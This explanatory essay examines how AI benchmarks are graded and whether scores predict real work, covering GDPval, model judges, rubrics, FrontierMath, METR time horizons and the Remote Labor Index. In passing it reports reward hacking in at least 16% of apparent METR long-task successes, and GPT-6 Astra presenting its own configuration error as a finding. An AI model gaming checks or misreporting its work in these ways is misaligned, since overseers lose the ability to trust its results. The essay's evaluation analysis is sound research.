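The published scores count ties as successes, so the real ceiling is probably somewhat higher, and graders may agree more or less often about newer models. Still, GPT-5.5's 84.9% could be close to the highest score these graders can give, which would explain why the leading models have scores close to that. OpenAI's results table for GPT-6 Astra doesn't include a GDPval score.

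The comparisons were not perfectly blind, because style could reveal which model had done the work. OpenAI's models used many dashes, Claude often wrote in the first person, and Grok sometimes named itself. Presentation also affected the results. Prompting GPT-5 to check its work, especially its layout, raised its win rate by five percentage points. The influence of presentation is less of a flaw here than on a public voting site, since a slide deck with text running off the page is worse work.

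A win rate also doesn't show how bad the losses are. When other professionals reviewed the comparisons GPT-5 had lost, about 29% of their ratings were "bad" or "catastrophic", including about 3% that were "catastrophic". In another 23%, they thought the model's work was better.

Artificial Analysis' *GDPval-AA v2.1 Benchmark* uses the same tasks but turns pairwise comparisons into ratings, which have no fixed maximum. In November 2026, Claude Opus 5.5 had 1866 points, Muse Wonder Full 1857 and Kimi K3.1 Pro 1856, each with a margin of error of about 26 points. At those ratings, Claude Opus 5.5 should beat Kimi K3.1 Pro in about 51% of comparisons, but the margins are too wide to confirm even that small lead, so the benchmark can't reliably separate the top three models despite having no maximum score.

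### Models as judges

A model judge costs far less than a professional. OpenAI trained one, based on GPT-5, to make the GDPval comparisons. It agreed with the professionals 66% of the time, while they agreed with each other 71% of the time. That gap is larger than it seems, because random guessing would produce about 50% agreement on evenly matched work, which puts the professionals 21 points above chance and the model 16. The model also could not reliably grade 12 of the 220 public tasks, for example because it had no internet access or struggled with sounds other than speech.

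The judge agreed less with the professionals when it graded OpenAI's stronger models. Patwardhan and colleagues connect this with earlier evidence that models favour their own answers. Strong work is also harder to tell apart from a professional's, which lowers agreement among people too, but the judge came closest to matching human agreement when it graded other companies' models. Someone comparing models from several companies should therefore avoid a judge built by one of them, or use a panel of judges.

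Model judges can also favour whichever answer comes first. If a judge picks the first of two equally good answers 55% of the time, the model that always goes first gains 35 Elo points. Researchers can cancel this bias by running each comparison in both orders. A preference for long answers is harder to remove, because swapping the order leaves the lengths unchanged. OpenAI adjusts scores for length on HealthBench Professional, a medical test that GPT-5.4 grades.

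The choice of judge can greatly change a result, as it did in Yin and colleagues' experiment. Agreement measured on one benchmark doesn't guarantee that a judge will grade well on another.

### Reviving saturated tests with a judge of judges

Two programs can pass the same tests even though one is better written. Chen, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *SEAL*, try to make saturated benchmarks informative again by having a model compare answers that the original scoring treats as equal. They took eight closely matched models on each of four old tests and ran a knockout tournament for every task:

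1. A model judge sorts the eight answers roughly by quality, so that strong ones don't meet in the first round.
2. The judge compares the answers in each match, using fixed principles and a checklist.
3. After each round, a *meta-judge* looks at which principles failed to separate the answers and writes more specific checks for the next round.

One task is to write a program that tests whether three numbers are all integers and one is the sum of the other two. The first checklist covered only whether the program handled details that the official tests missed. The meta-judge replaced it with concrete checks, such as whether the program examines all three numbers and rejects 3.0, which is a whole number but isn't stored as an integer.

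Comparing all eight answers with one another takes 28 comparisons per task. The tournament takes about 12 model calls. On the programming test HumanEval, it cost $58.67 instead of $173.79. The table shows how closely the rankings from the original scores and from the tournament match the ranking from all 28 comparisons. A correlation of 1 means the same order, and −1 means the reverse.

| Benchmark | Original scores | Tournament |
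|---|---|---|
| HumanEval (programming) | 0.43 | 0.95 |
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | −0.57 | 0.83 |
| MMLU (exam questions) | 0.79 | 1.00 |
| BFCL-v2 (use of software tools) | 0.71 | 0.98 |

The tournament is evidently a good shortcut for the full set of comparisons. But a model judge made those comparisons too, so the table doesn't show that either ranking is right. On GSM8K, the judge tended to rank models with more correct answers lower. With eight models, that could be chance, but it could also mean that the judge was rewarding clear explanations, which GSM8K was not meant to measure.

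The rankings were also stable, with an average correlation of 0.97 between four complete runs on HumanEval. But stable rankings can still be wrong, since a judge that always preferred longer programs would be just as consistent. To show that the method has made a saturated benchmark useful again, someone would have to compare its rankings with those of expert programmers, or with the models' results on harder tasks.

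### What a checklist can measure

Rubrics, which developers also use as training rewards, reduce how much a judge has to decide. Chen, Han and colleagues distinguish three levels of detail. A *holistic* judgement gives one overall mark, an *analytic* rubric scores several qualities separately, and an *atomic* rubric consists only of yes-or-no questions.

The band's stage plan shows how this works. "Is this a good plan?" has no answer key, but the request contains many details that a grader can check:

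- The plan fits on one landscape page, with the front of the stage at the bottom.
- Both lead singers' microphones have a split that feeds their in-ear monitors.
- The drummer has a monitor speaker at about the ten o'clock position.
- The accordion and the acoustic guitar each have a connection box on stage.
- The numbers on the monitor speakers run counterclockwise from stage right.

Two graders will agree much more often about the drummer's speaker than about the overall quality of the plan. A less capable judge can also apply the list, because somebody who knows the job has already decided what matters. That person has to spend time writing the list, but it can then be used to grade every new model. *Joules-to-GDP* (2026) adds 83 tasks with rubrics to GDPval's public set, covering another 36 occupations. The new tasks take a median of four hours of expert work, compared with 2.3 for GDPval.

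A plan could meet all five criteria and still be useless to a stage crew, perhaps because the labels overlap or because it shows a sixth musician who doesn't exist. A rubric also gives the same credit to a plan that barely meets a criterion as to one that meets it elegantly, and gives no credit for a good idea that the rubric's writer did not expect. Adding up points can hide a fatal mistake. If each criterion is worth 20%, a plan that meets the other four but leaves the singers unable to hear themselves scores 80%.

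Artificial Analysis had to add a check to its version of a legal benchmark from the company Harvey. Three judges grade each document criterion by criterion, but a document now gets no credit if it contains a serious invented claim, even if it meets every criterion. Finding such claims means comparing the document with its sources, which works well when the sources are part of the task, but not for advice that draws on general knowledge.

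### Problems nobody has solved

A program can recognise a correct answer to some problems that no one has solved. By the end of July 2026, Epoch AI's *FrontierMath: Open Problems* had 50 such problems, which mathematicians had seriously tried and failed to solve. Epoch AI's *About FrontierMath* explains that each problem has its own verifier, which Epoch tests on similar problems with known solutions. When a verifier accepts an AI system's answer, a mathematician must confirm it before Epoch counts it on its main chart.

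One problem was to find a Hadamard matrix of order 668, a square grid of 1s and −1s with 668 rows and columns, in which any two rows match in exactly half of their places. There are about 10^134,000 ways to fill the grid, so trying them all is hopeless. Checking a proposed solution means comparing 222,778 pairs of rows, about 149 million pairs of numbers, which a computer can do very quickly.

In August 2026, Epoch marked the problem as solved by AI, after three people and Claude found a matrix. *New Hadamard matrices* includes a guess that the system improved some measure of how close a grid was to a solution until it found an exact solution. If so, the check also guided the search, as Wei's condition of a continuous reward would suggest.

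The method works only when the answer is an object that a program can check. A verifier can confirm that a matrix has the required properties, but not that no such matrix exists, and most open problems in mathematics ask for a general proof. Epoch AI acknowledges that the set therefore leans towards combinatorics and number theory, and that AI may be especially good at this kind of problem. Between 10% and 40% of the problems may have no solution that the verifiers could accept, so a model's failure on a problem may not reflect its ability.

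Verifiers can also be wrong. Epoch AI removed two problems because their verifiers might miss correct solutions, according to the change log on its *FrontierMath* page. Verifiers also don't measure whether a result matters. In Epoch's *First AI solution on FrontierMath*, Will Brian, the mathematician who proposed the first problem that AI solved, expected the solution to be publishable in a specialist journal. Epoch later removed the problem because it judged it not notable enough.

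Deciding who solved a problem takes judgement as well. Epoch first credited a result about a symmetry group called M23 to people alone, because one of them had said nobody could separate their ideas from the AI's. In September, Epoch introduced a "human + AI" label for cases where AI was essential but did not work alone.

The First Proof project, which Adamczewski and Bloom describe, asked 30 experts to review 39 AI-written proofs. Two or three experts reviewed each proof without knowing who wrote it. They could also assess originality and clarity, which proof-checking software does not, but they would have to repeat the work for every new AI system.

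Human refereeing is hard to sustain at the pace AI now produces results. In October 2026, OpenAI released 372 mathematical results at once. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) reports that 42% came with a complete proof in Lean. The remaining 216 or so would need between 430 and 650 referee reports at First Proof's rate. The Lean proofs need human review too, because the checker guarantees only that a proof establishes the formal statement. Somebody has to confirm that this statement means the same as the original problem, and nobody had done so by 10 October.

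### When the grader is weaker than the system

The proof checker Lean can check the work of far more capable models because each step of a formal proof is simple. People or models judging a legal memo or a business plan don't have such simple steps to check, so they tend to miss mistakes that take more skill to notice than they have.

Suppose one model makes a serious mistake in 10% of its reports, and a reviewer notices 80% of these mistakes. A second model makes a serious mistake in 20% of its reports but writes so persuasively that the reviewer notices only 20% of the mistakes. The reviewer finds serious mistakes in 8% of the first model's reports and 4% of the second's, and concludes that the second model makes them half as often, when it actually makes them twice as often. Adding reviewers doesn't help if they all miss the same mistakes.

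GDPval's graders may be approaching this position. They come from the same occupations as the people whose work GPT-5.5 equalled or beat in 84.9% of comparisons, so they increasingly have to judge work that is better than their own. They can still do this, since people can recognise a good novel without being able to write one. But it is harder to tell whether a grader prefers the model's work because it is better or because it looks more professional.

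A capable model can also help its graders. On TheoPhysEval, GPT-6 Astra made corrections that the experts could confirm by redoing the calculations. A business strategy can't be checked this way. If a model persuades an expert to change a grade on one, the expert may have learned something or may just have lost the argument, and the new grade doesn't show which.

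## Whether benchmark scores predict performance on real work

A company that wants to give a job to an AI model needs to know how large a job the model can manage and how often the result will be usable. An exam score measures neither of these. METR tries to make test results easier to interpret by measuring a task's difficulty by how long a person would need to do it.

### Timing tasks on people

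The tasks in METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* come mainly from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and a program can check the results. One task is to speed up a trade-execution program by writing code for graphics chips, without changing what the program does. This takes people about eight hours, according to Understanding AI.

METR pays professionals with an average of about five years' experience to attempt the tasks as quickly as they can. A task's length is the geometric mean of the successful times, so if one person needs two hours and another eight, it counts as √(2 × 8) = 4 hours. For some tasks METR has no reliable times and uses an expert's estimate. An AI model then attempts each task six times, and METR fits a logistic curve to the results, which we can write as

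P = 1 / (1 + (t / h)^β)

where *P* is the chance that the model succeeds, *t* is the human time and *β* sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. The chance is 50% when *t* equals *h*, so *h* is the model's 50% horizon. The 80% horizon is the length at which the same curve passes through 80%.

A 12-hour horizon refers to how long the tasks take people, not how long the model works. Models usually finish several times faster. Completing many short tasks does not give a model a long horizon, because METR counts a thousand separate one-hour mathematics problems as a one-hour task done a thousand times.

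According to a review on emptysqua.re, GPT-2, released in 2019, had a 50% horizon of two seconds. Claude 3.7 Sonnet reached 50 minutes in early 2025, and Claude Opus 4.6 reached about 12 hours a year later. METR first estimated that the horizon doubled every seven months. For models since 2024, *METR Time Horizons* puts the doubling time at about three and a half months.

### Half the time or most of the time

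Few employers would accept work that fails half the time. Toby Ord has proposed a simple way to estimate the horizons for higher success rates from the 50% horizon. He assumes that a model is equally likely to go wrong in every minute of a task, so a model that completes half of all 12-hour tasks should complete a quarter of all 24-hour tasks. If *t* is the length of the task and *h* is the 50% horizon, the chance of success is 2^(−t/h). This equals 80% when *t* is about 0.32*h*, so the 80% horizon should be about a third of the 50% horizon.

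The measured gap is much wider. Metavert's *METR Benchmarking* cites a METR report from May 2026 that put the best public models at about 12 hours for 50% success and 1.5 hours for 80%, a ratio of eight. In METR's formula, that ratio means *β* is 2/3. The table compares the two curves.

| Human time for the task | Success with a constant failure rate | Success on METR's curve |
|---|---|---|
| 10 minutes | 99% | 95% |
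| 1.5 hours | 92% | 80% |
| 12 hours | 50% | 50% |
| 48 hours | 6% | 28% |

This is likely because tasks of the same length differ greatly in how hard they are for a model. GPT-5 has a time horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, METR found that it always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. A model like this fails at some short tasks every time but can still do some very long ones, which makes the real curve flatter than Ord's.

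The gap between Ord's model and METR's curve grows as the required reliability rises. For an AI model with a 50% horizon of 12 hours, Ord's model gives a 99% horizon of about 10 minutes, while METR's curve gives 44 seconds. Both figures are very uncertain. METR doesn't publish a 99% horizon because measuring one would require many more very short tasks, and a few broken tasks could change the result. Still, the 50% horizon is of little use to someone who can't easily check the AI model's work.

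### When a test runs out of long tasks

Although a time horizon has no upper limit, METR's set of tasks limits how long a horizon it can measure. In January 2026, METR added longer tasks and acknowledged that relatively few tasks were still hard for the latest models (METR, 2026). That month, Ajeya Cotra, who later joined METR, predicted a horizon of about 24 hours by the end of the year. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) reports that Opus 4.6 reached half that within weeks. But the 95% confidence interval for Opus 4.6 ran from 5.3 to 66 hours, because the set had few very long tasks and METR had often estimated how long they would take people instead of timing them.

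In May, METR added a warning to its chart that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable. In June, METR (2026) ran Claude Mythos 5 on 38 of its hardest software tasks and couldn't establish an upper limit on its ability. The model still sometimes misread subtle instructions, and on an open-ended research task it chose poor measures of success to pursue. By November, METR (2026) judged Mythos 5.2 substantially better than Fable 5.1 on checkable tasks. It based this judgment mainly on one contest to speed up the training of a small language model and on information from Anthropic.

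Successes also become harder to check as tasks get longer. According to Metavert, METR's reviewers judged that at least 16% of apparent successes on tasks longer than eight hours were illegitimate because of reward hacking.

Two other analysts have tested how far the time horizons depend on METR's methods. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, points out that METR leaves failed attempts out of its human task times. If one person finishes a task in four hours and two others give up after ten, it counts as a four-hour task. Allowing for failed attempts raises the horizons by 28% to 47%. A consistent error in the human times, as large as the usual difference between two people, could shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. The doubling time changes by less than 10% in every version of the analysis, because an error that multiplies every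 horizon by the same number doesn't change the growth rate.

Fithian (2026), *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed 228 tasks and 26 models and found that tasks between 2 and 30 minutes long are almost equally hard for AI. Raising a model's time horizon from 3 to 30 minutes is therefore much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. Some of the rapid growth in earlier horizons came from models passing through this range, but the leading models are now far beyond it. The trend is therefore more reliable than any single horizon, and claims such as "this model can do a day and a half of work" are the least reliable use of the data.

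### Code that passes and code that people want

Automatic tests check whether code works, but a software project's maintainers also care whether it is readable and follows the project's conventions. METR asked maintainers to review AI-written changes that had passed the tests in SWE-bench, and they would have rejected about half, according to *AI Time Horizons Double Every Seven Months, METR Study Shows* (2026). If that share applied to a model scoring 80%, its changes would be acceptable on about 40% of the tasks.

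However, a rejected change may need only small repairs, and human contributors usually get comments and a chance to revise. The result is therefore a better measure of how much work a model leaves for its reviewers than of how many tasks it cannot do.

To find out whether AI saves time overall, METR ran a trial in 2025 in which experienced developers worked on open-source projects they knew well. METR randomly chose the tasks on which they could use AI. *METR's Time Horizon Metric Reveals AI's Exponential Task Gains* reports that developers were 19% slower with the models of early 2025, although they believed AI had made them faster. METR later repeated the trial with newer tools and concluded in early 2026 that AI had probably begun to save time. It couldn't reliably estimate how much, because many developers kept tasks out of the trial that they no longer wanted to do without AI.

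The slowdown is compatible with the rapid growth in horizons because METR bases its task lengths on people who are new to the code, and an experienced maintainer is much quicker. Suppose a fix takes a newcomer two hours and a maintainer 30 minutes. If explaining the problem to a model, waiting and checking the result takes 40 minutes in all, the same model with the same benchmark result saves the newcomer 80 minutes and delays the maintainer by 10.

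Better models seem to help people more, at least on a task whose results are easy to check. In METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), a pilot experiment, participants had eight hours to speed up a script for training a model and were randomly assigned either Opus 4.6 or the newer Fable 5. The Fable group took about 4.4 hours to match what the Opus group achieved in eight, which is 1.8 times as fast. The experiment compared only these two models, so it doesn't show how people would have done without AI. A script's running time is also easy to measure, and the gain might be smaller on a project whose success takes months to judge.

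### Real freelance projects

The Remote Labor Index, built by the Center for AI Safety and Scale Labs, consists of 240 projects that clients had commissioned in fields such as architecture, video, graphic design and data analysis. Human evaluators compare the AI's files with those of the paid professional, and the *automation rate* is the share of projects on which they consider the AI's work at least as good.

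In one project, a client wants a 3D model of an engagement ring with a different stone, and realistic pictures of it in two colours of gold. In another, a homeowner sends a scanned floor plan, photographs and measurements, and needs a clean plan, furniture layouts and pictures of the redesigned bathroom. GPT-5.5 produced an attractive picture of the bathroom, but it used an image generator to make the picture, and the 3D model it delivered was crude and untextured.

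The best agent completed 2.5% of the projects, or six, when the index appeared in October 2025. By mid-2026, the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* reported 6.3% for GPT-5.5, 8.3% for Claude Opus 4.8 and 15.8% for Claude Fable 5. In November, Anthropic reported 41.3%, or about 99 projects, for Claude Fable 5.2 at high effort, and about 21% for both Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra.

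Better models explain only part of this rise, because the test conditions also improved. The newer agents could use more than 30 professional programs on a full desktop and had up to 24 hours per project. A second agent reviewed each result as a demanding client would and sent it back for revision. These conditions are closer to how a company would use AI, so the current figure is more realistic, but it is harder to tell how much of the growth since 2025 came from better models.

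The Center for AI Safety also tried to replace the human evaluators with an AI judge. It calibrated the judge on work by older models, 3.3% of which people had accepted, and then tested it on newer models. The judge accepted 17.9% of GPT-5.5's work, nearly three times as much as people did, and 18.8% of Opus 4.8's, more than twice as much. A judge has to open the 3D file in the right program and look at the geometry to notice the fake bathroom picture, and AI judges are still bad at this. The judge ranked the models in almost the right order, although its acceptance rates were far too high.

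Ordinary benchmarks can rank models in the same order as their performance on real work without predicting the size of the difference. The October *Epoch Brief* (Mantell and Stewart, 2026) lists Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra as tied for first place on Epoch's capability index, and their automation rates are also about the same. Fable 5.2 later beat both models on both measures. It led Astra by five points on the index but produced twice as many acceptable projects, which nobody could have predicted from the index alone.

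Scores also differ widely between tests of professional work. GPT-5.5 matched or beat professionals in 84.9% of comparisons on GDPval and 6.3% on the Remote Labor Index. GDPval's tasks typically take a day and produce a document, and their instructions are fairly complete. The Remote Labor Index uses freelance projects, which more often require specialised software and close inspection of the result. For a particular job, the more relevant score is therefore the one from the test it more closely resembles.

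### Work inside research organisations

Epoch AI tested six models on its own staff's work. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) describes the tasks, which included designing graphics, analysing data and planning research. Epoch graded the results by the standards it applies to employees. The two best models, Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, met 65% of the criteria on average, but Epoch would still have rejected the work or sent it back for revision on every task.

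The missing 35% can include mistakes like the one GPT-6 Astra made in its pilot experiment. It set the answer length limit so low that 22% of the runs returned no answer, then reported these failures as an important finding about the tested models. A researcher who checked the report only for clear writing and correct arithmetic would have missed the mistake, and any work built on that finding would have been wrong.

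Epoch removed one task, making a basic chart, because Fable 5.1 usually produces an acceptable chart on the first try. Epoch now partly automates this step in its daily work. In November, Hong tested six models, including Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, the top two on Epoch's index, and none met the standard for an employee.

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) measures the company's own use of agents. The agents complete 46% of the delegated research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, according to The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026). Success varies widely by type of task. Udinmwen's *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (2026) reports that the agents succeed at 79% of jobs checking on training runs but fail at 75% of complex coding for the software that runs finished models.

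*The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares such internal figures with horizons extrapolated from Epoch's index. At 80% success, the extrapolated horizons are 33 times as long as OpenAI's and 41 times as long as Google's for the same models. For the best model of 1 September 2026, the extrapolation gives 26.7 hours, which Naam puts at 133 times OpenAI's internal figure, implying an internal figure of about 12 minutes.

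Much of this gap may come from setting the required success rate at 80%. Some tasks that people delegate are impossible or too vague for anyone to complete, as Naam also discusses. If 15% of tasks are like this, a model has to complete 94% of the others to reach 80% overall, but only 59% of them to reach 50%. If more than 20% are, even a perfect model has no 80% horizon. METR avoids this problem by choosing well-specified tasks, which is one way its tests differ from real work.

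At a 50% success rate, the gap is much smaller. OpenAI's agents succeeded on 46% of tasks of two to four hours, which suggests a 50% horizon of two or three hours. METR's tests put the horizon of the best public models at about 12 hours in early 2026, four to six times as long. The true ratio is probably larger, because OpenAI's agents were newer than those models. Ryan Greenblatt's estimate that the horizon for typical work at AI companies is a third to half of METR's also implies a gap, but now looks optimistic. Benchmarks evidently overstate the length of real tasks that a model can handle, and the size of the overstatement depends on the success rate required.

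### Waves, tides and pass marks

Time horizons also help estimate how suddenly AI will master a given task. On METR's curve with *β* = 2/3, success at a task of fixed length rises from 10% to 90% as the horizon grows 729-fold, or nine and a half doublings. At four months per doubling, that takes a little over three years. MIT FutureTech's *New MIT research overturns prior view* (2026) describes the worry that surges like this across the economy could take workers by surprise.

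The MIT study *Crashing Waves vs. Rising Tides* distinguishes two patterns of AI progress. In a *crashing wave*, AI quickly goes from failing to succeeding at one set of tasks while remaining poor at others. In a *rising tide*, it improves gradually at many kinds of task at once. The study's worker evaluations fit the rising tide pattern better. The study estimates that the failure rate halves every 2.2 to 2.8 years. At that pace, it would take seven to nine years to fall from 90% to 10%.

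The Remote Labor Index also does not show the pattern that METR's method assumes, in which models succeed less often on projects that take people longer. Models could not do some quick jobs, such as transcribing music or trying out a real-time game, but they finished in minutes some digital art and programming that would take a person hours. How long a task takes people is a poor measure of its difficulty for models across a wide range of work, though it is a good one within software.

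These findings don't rule out sudden change for particular workers. If AI went from 10% to 90% success in ten occupations, one occupation each year, the average across all ten would rise by a steady eight points a year for a decade, even though the change in each occupation happened within a single year.

The way we score a task can also make steady progress look sudden. One researcher asked 12 models, released over three years, to reproduce an experiment from a 2018 AI safety paper, and gave each model three attempts. In the experiment, two players argue about which digit an image shows, and one of them has to defend a false answer. They take turns revealing pixels to a judge, a small neural network that sees only six of them. The researcher listed 14 requirements for a correct program and counted how many each attempt met.

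Almost every attempt before GPT-5 failed when judged only as right or wrong, and most succeeded from GPT-5 onward. But the number of requirements met had been rising since GPT-3.5. GPT-4 Turbo left empty placeholders for the hardest parts. OpenAI's o1 was the first to build a real search over the players' moves. The programs by o3 and GPT-4.1 looked mostly correct but contained small errors, such as a missing minus sign that made the lying player cooperate with the honest one. All three attempts by GPT-5.6 succeeded.

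This was one task, and the 2018 paper had been public for years, so newer models may also have known more about the experiment. But the mechanism applies to other tasks too. Suppose an employee's task has 20 requirements and a model meets each independently with the same probability. At 65% per requirement, it meets all 20 about once in 5,500 attempts. At 95% it does so 36% of the time, and at 99%, 82%. A manager who accepts only finished work would accept almost nothing for years and then a great deal within a short time. Epoch's models, at 65%, could be early on such a curve, which would explain why higher benchmark scores haven't yet produced work that Epoch would accept.

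### A delay or a different kind of ability

If performance on real work only lags behind benchmark scores, it should follow a similar path later. Scores on the Remote Labor Index fit this pattern well. They rose from 2.5% to 41.3% in 13 months, a gain of 3.3 units on the log-odds scale. At the same pace, they would pass 90% in about ten more months, assuming the remaining projects are harder versions of the ones models can already do. Scores on FrontierMath Tier 4 rose nearly twice as fast on the same scale.

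METR's newest tests give a reason to doubt that assumption for some work. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues updated METR's measurements in November and warned that capabilities relevant to AI R&D are becoming harder to measure (*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, 2026). Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR added tasks that call for judgement. In one, models designed new tests of AI for METR's researchers, who considered none of the designs useful. In another, models rated philosophical arguments and did worse than people. Sayash Kapoor, a computer scientist quoted in the same article, welcomed the more creative tests and was not surprised by the results.

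However, judging designs only as useful or not useful can hide gradual improvement. Each generation of models could be producing designs that are closer to useful, as happened with the programs for the 2018 experiment before GPT-5, and METR's researchers would still reject all of them. Partial scores for several generations of models on the same design task would help to show whether this is happening. If the scores have risen along with the time horizons on checkable tasks, judgement is mostly lagging behind the skills those tasks measure. If the scores have stayed flat while those horizons grew from minutes to hours, judgement is more likely to be a separate ability that current training does little to improve.

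For work with a clear request and a result the client can inspect, the gap between benchmark scores and real performance is better explained as a delay, because the best models went from completing almost no freelance projects acceptably to completing two in five within about a year. Benchmark scores predict fairly well which model will do such work better and whether models are getting better or worse at it. They are less useful for predicting whether a particular piece of work will be good enough to use, and least useful for jobs in which someone first has to decide what is worth doing.
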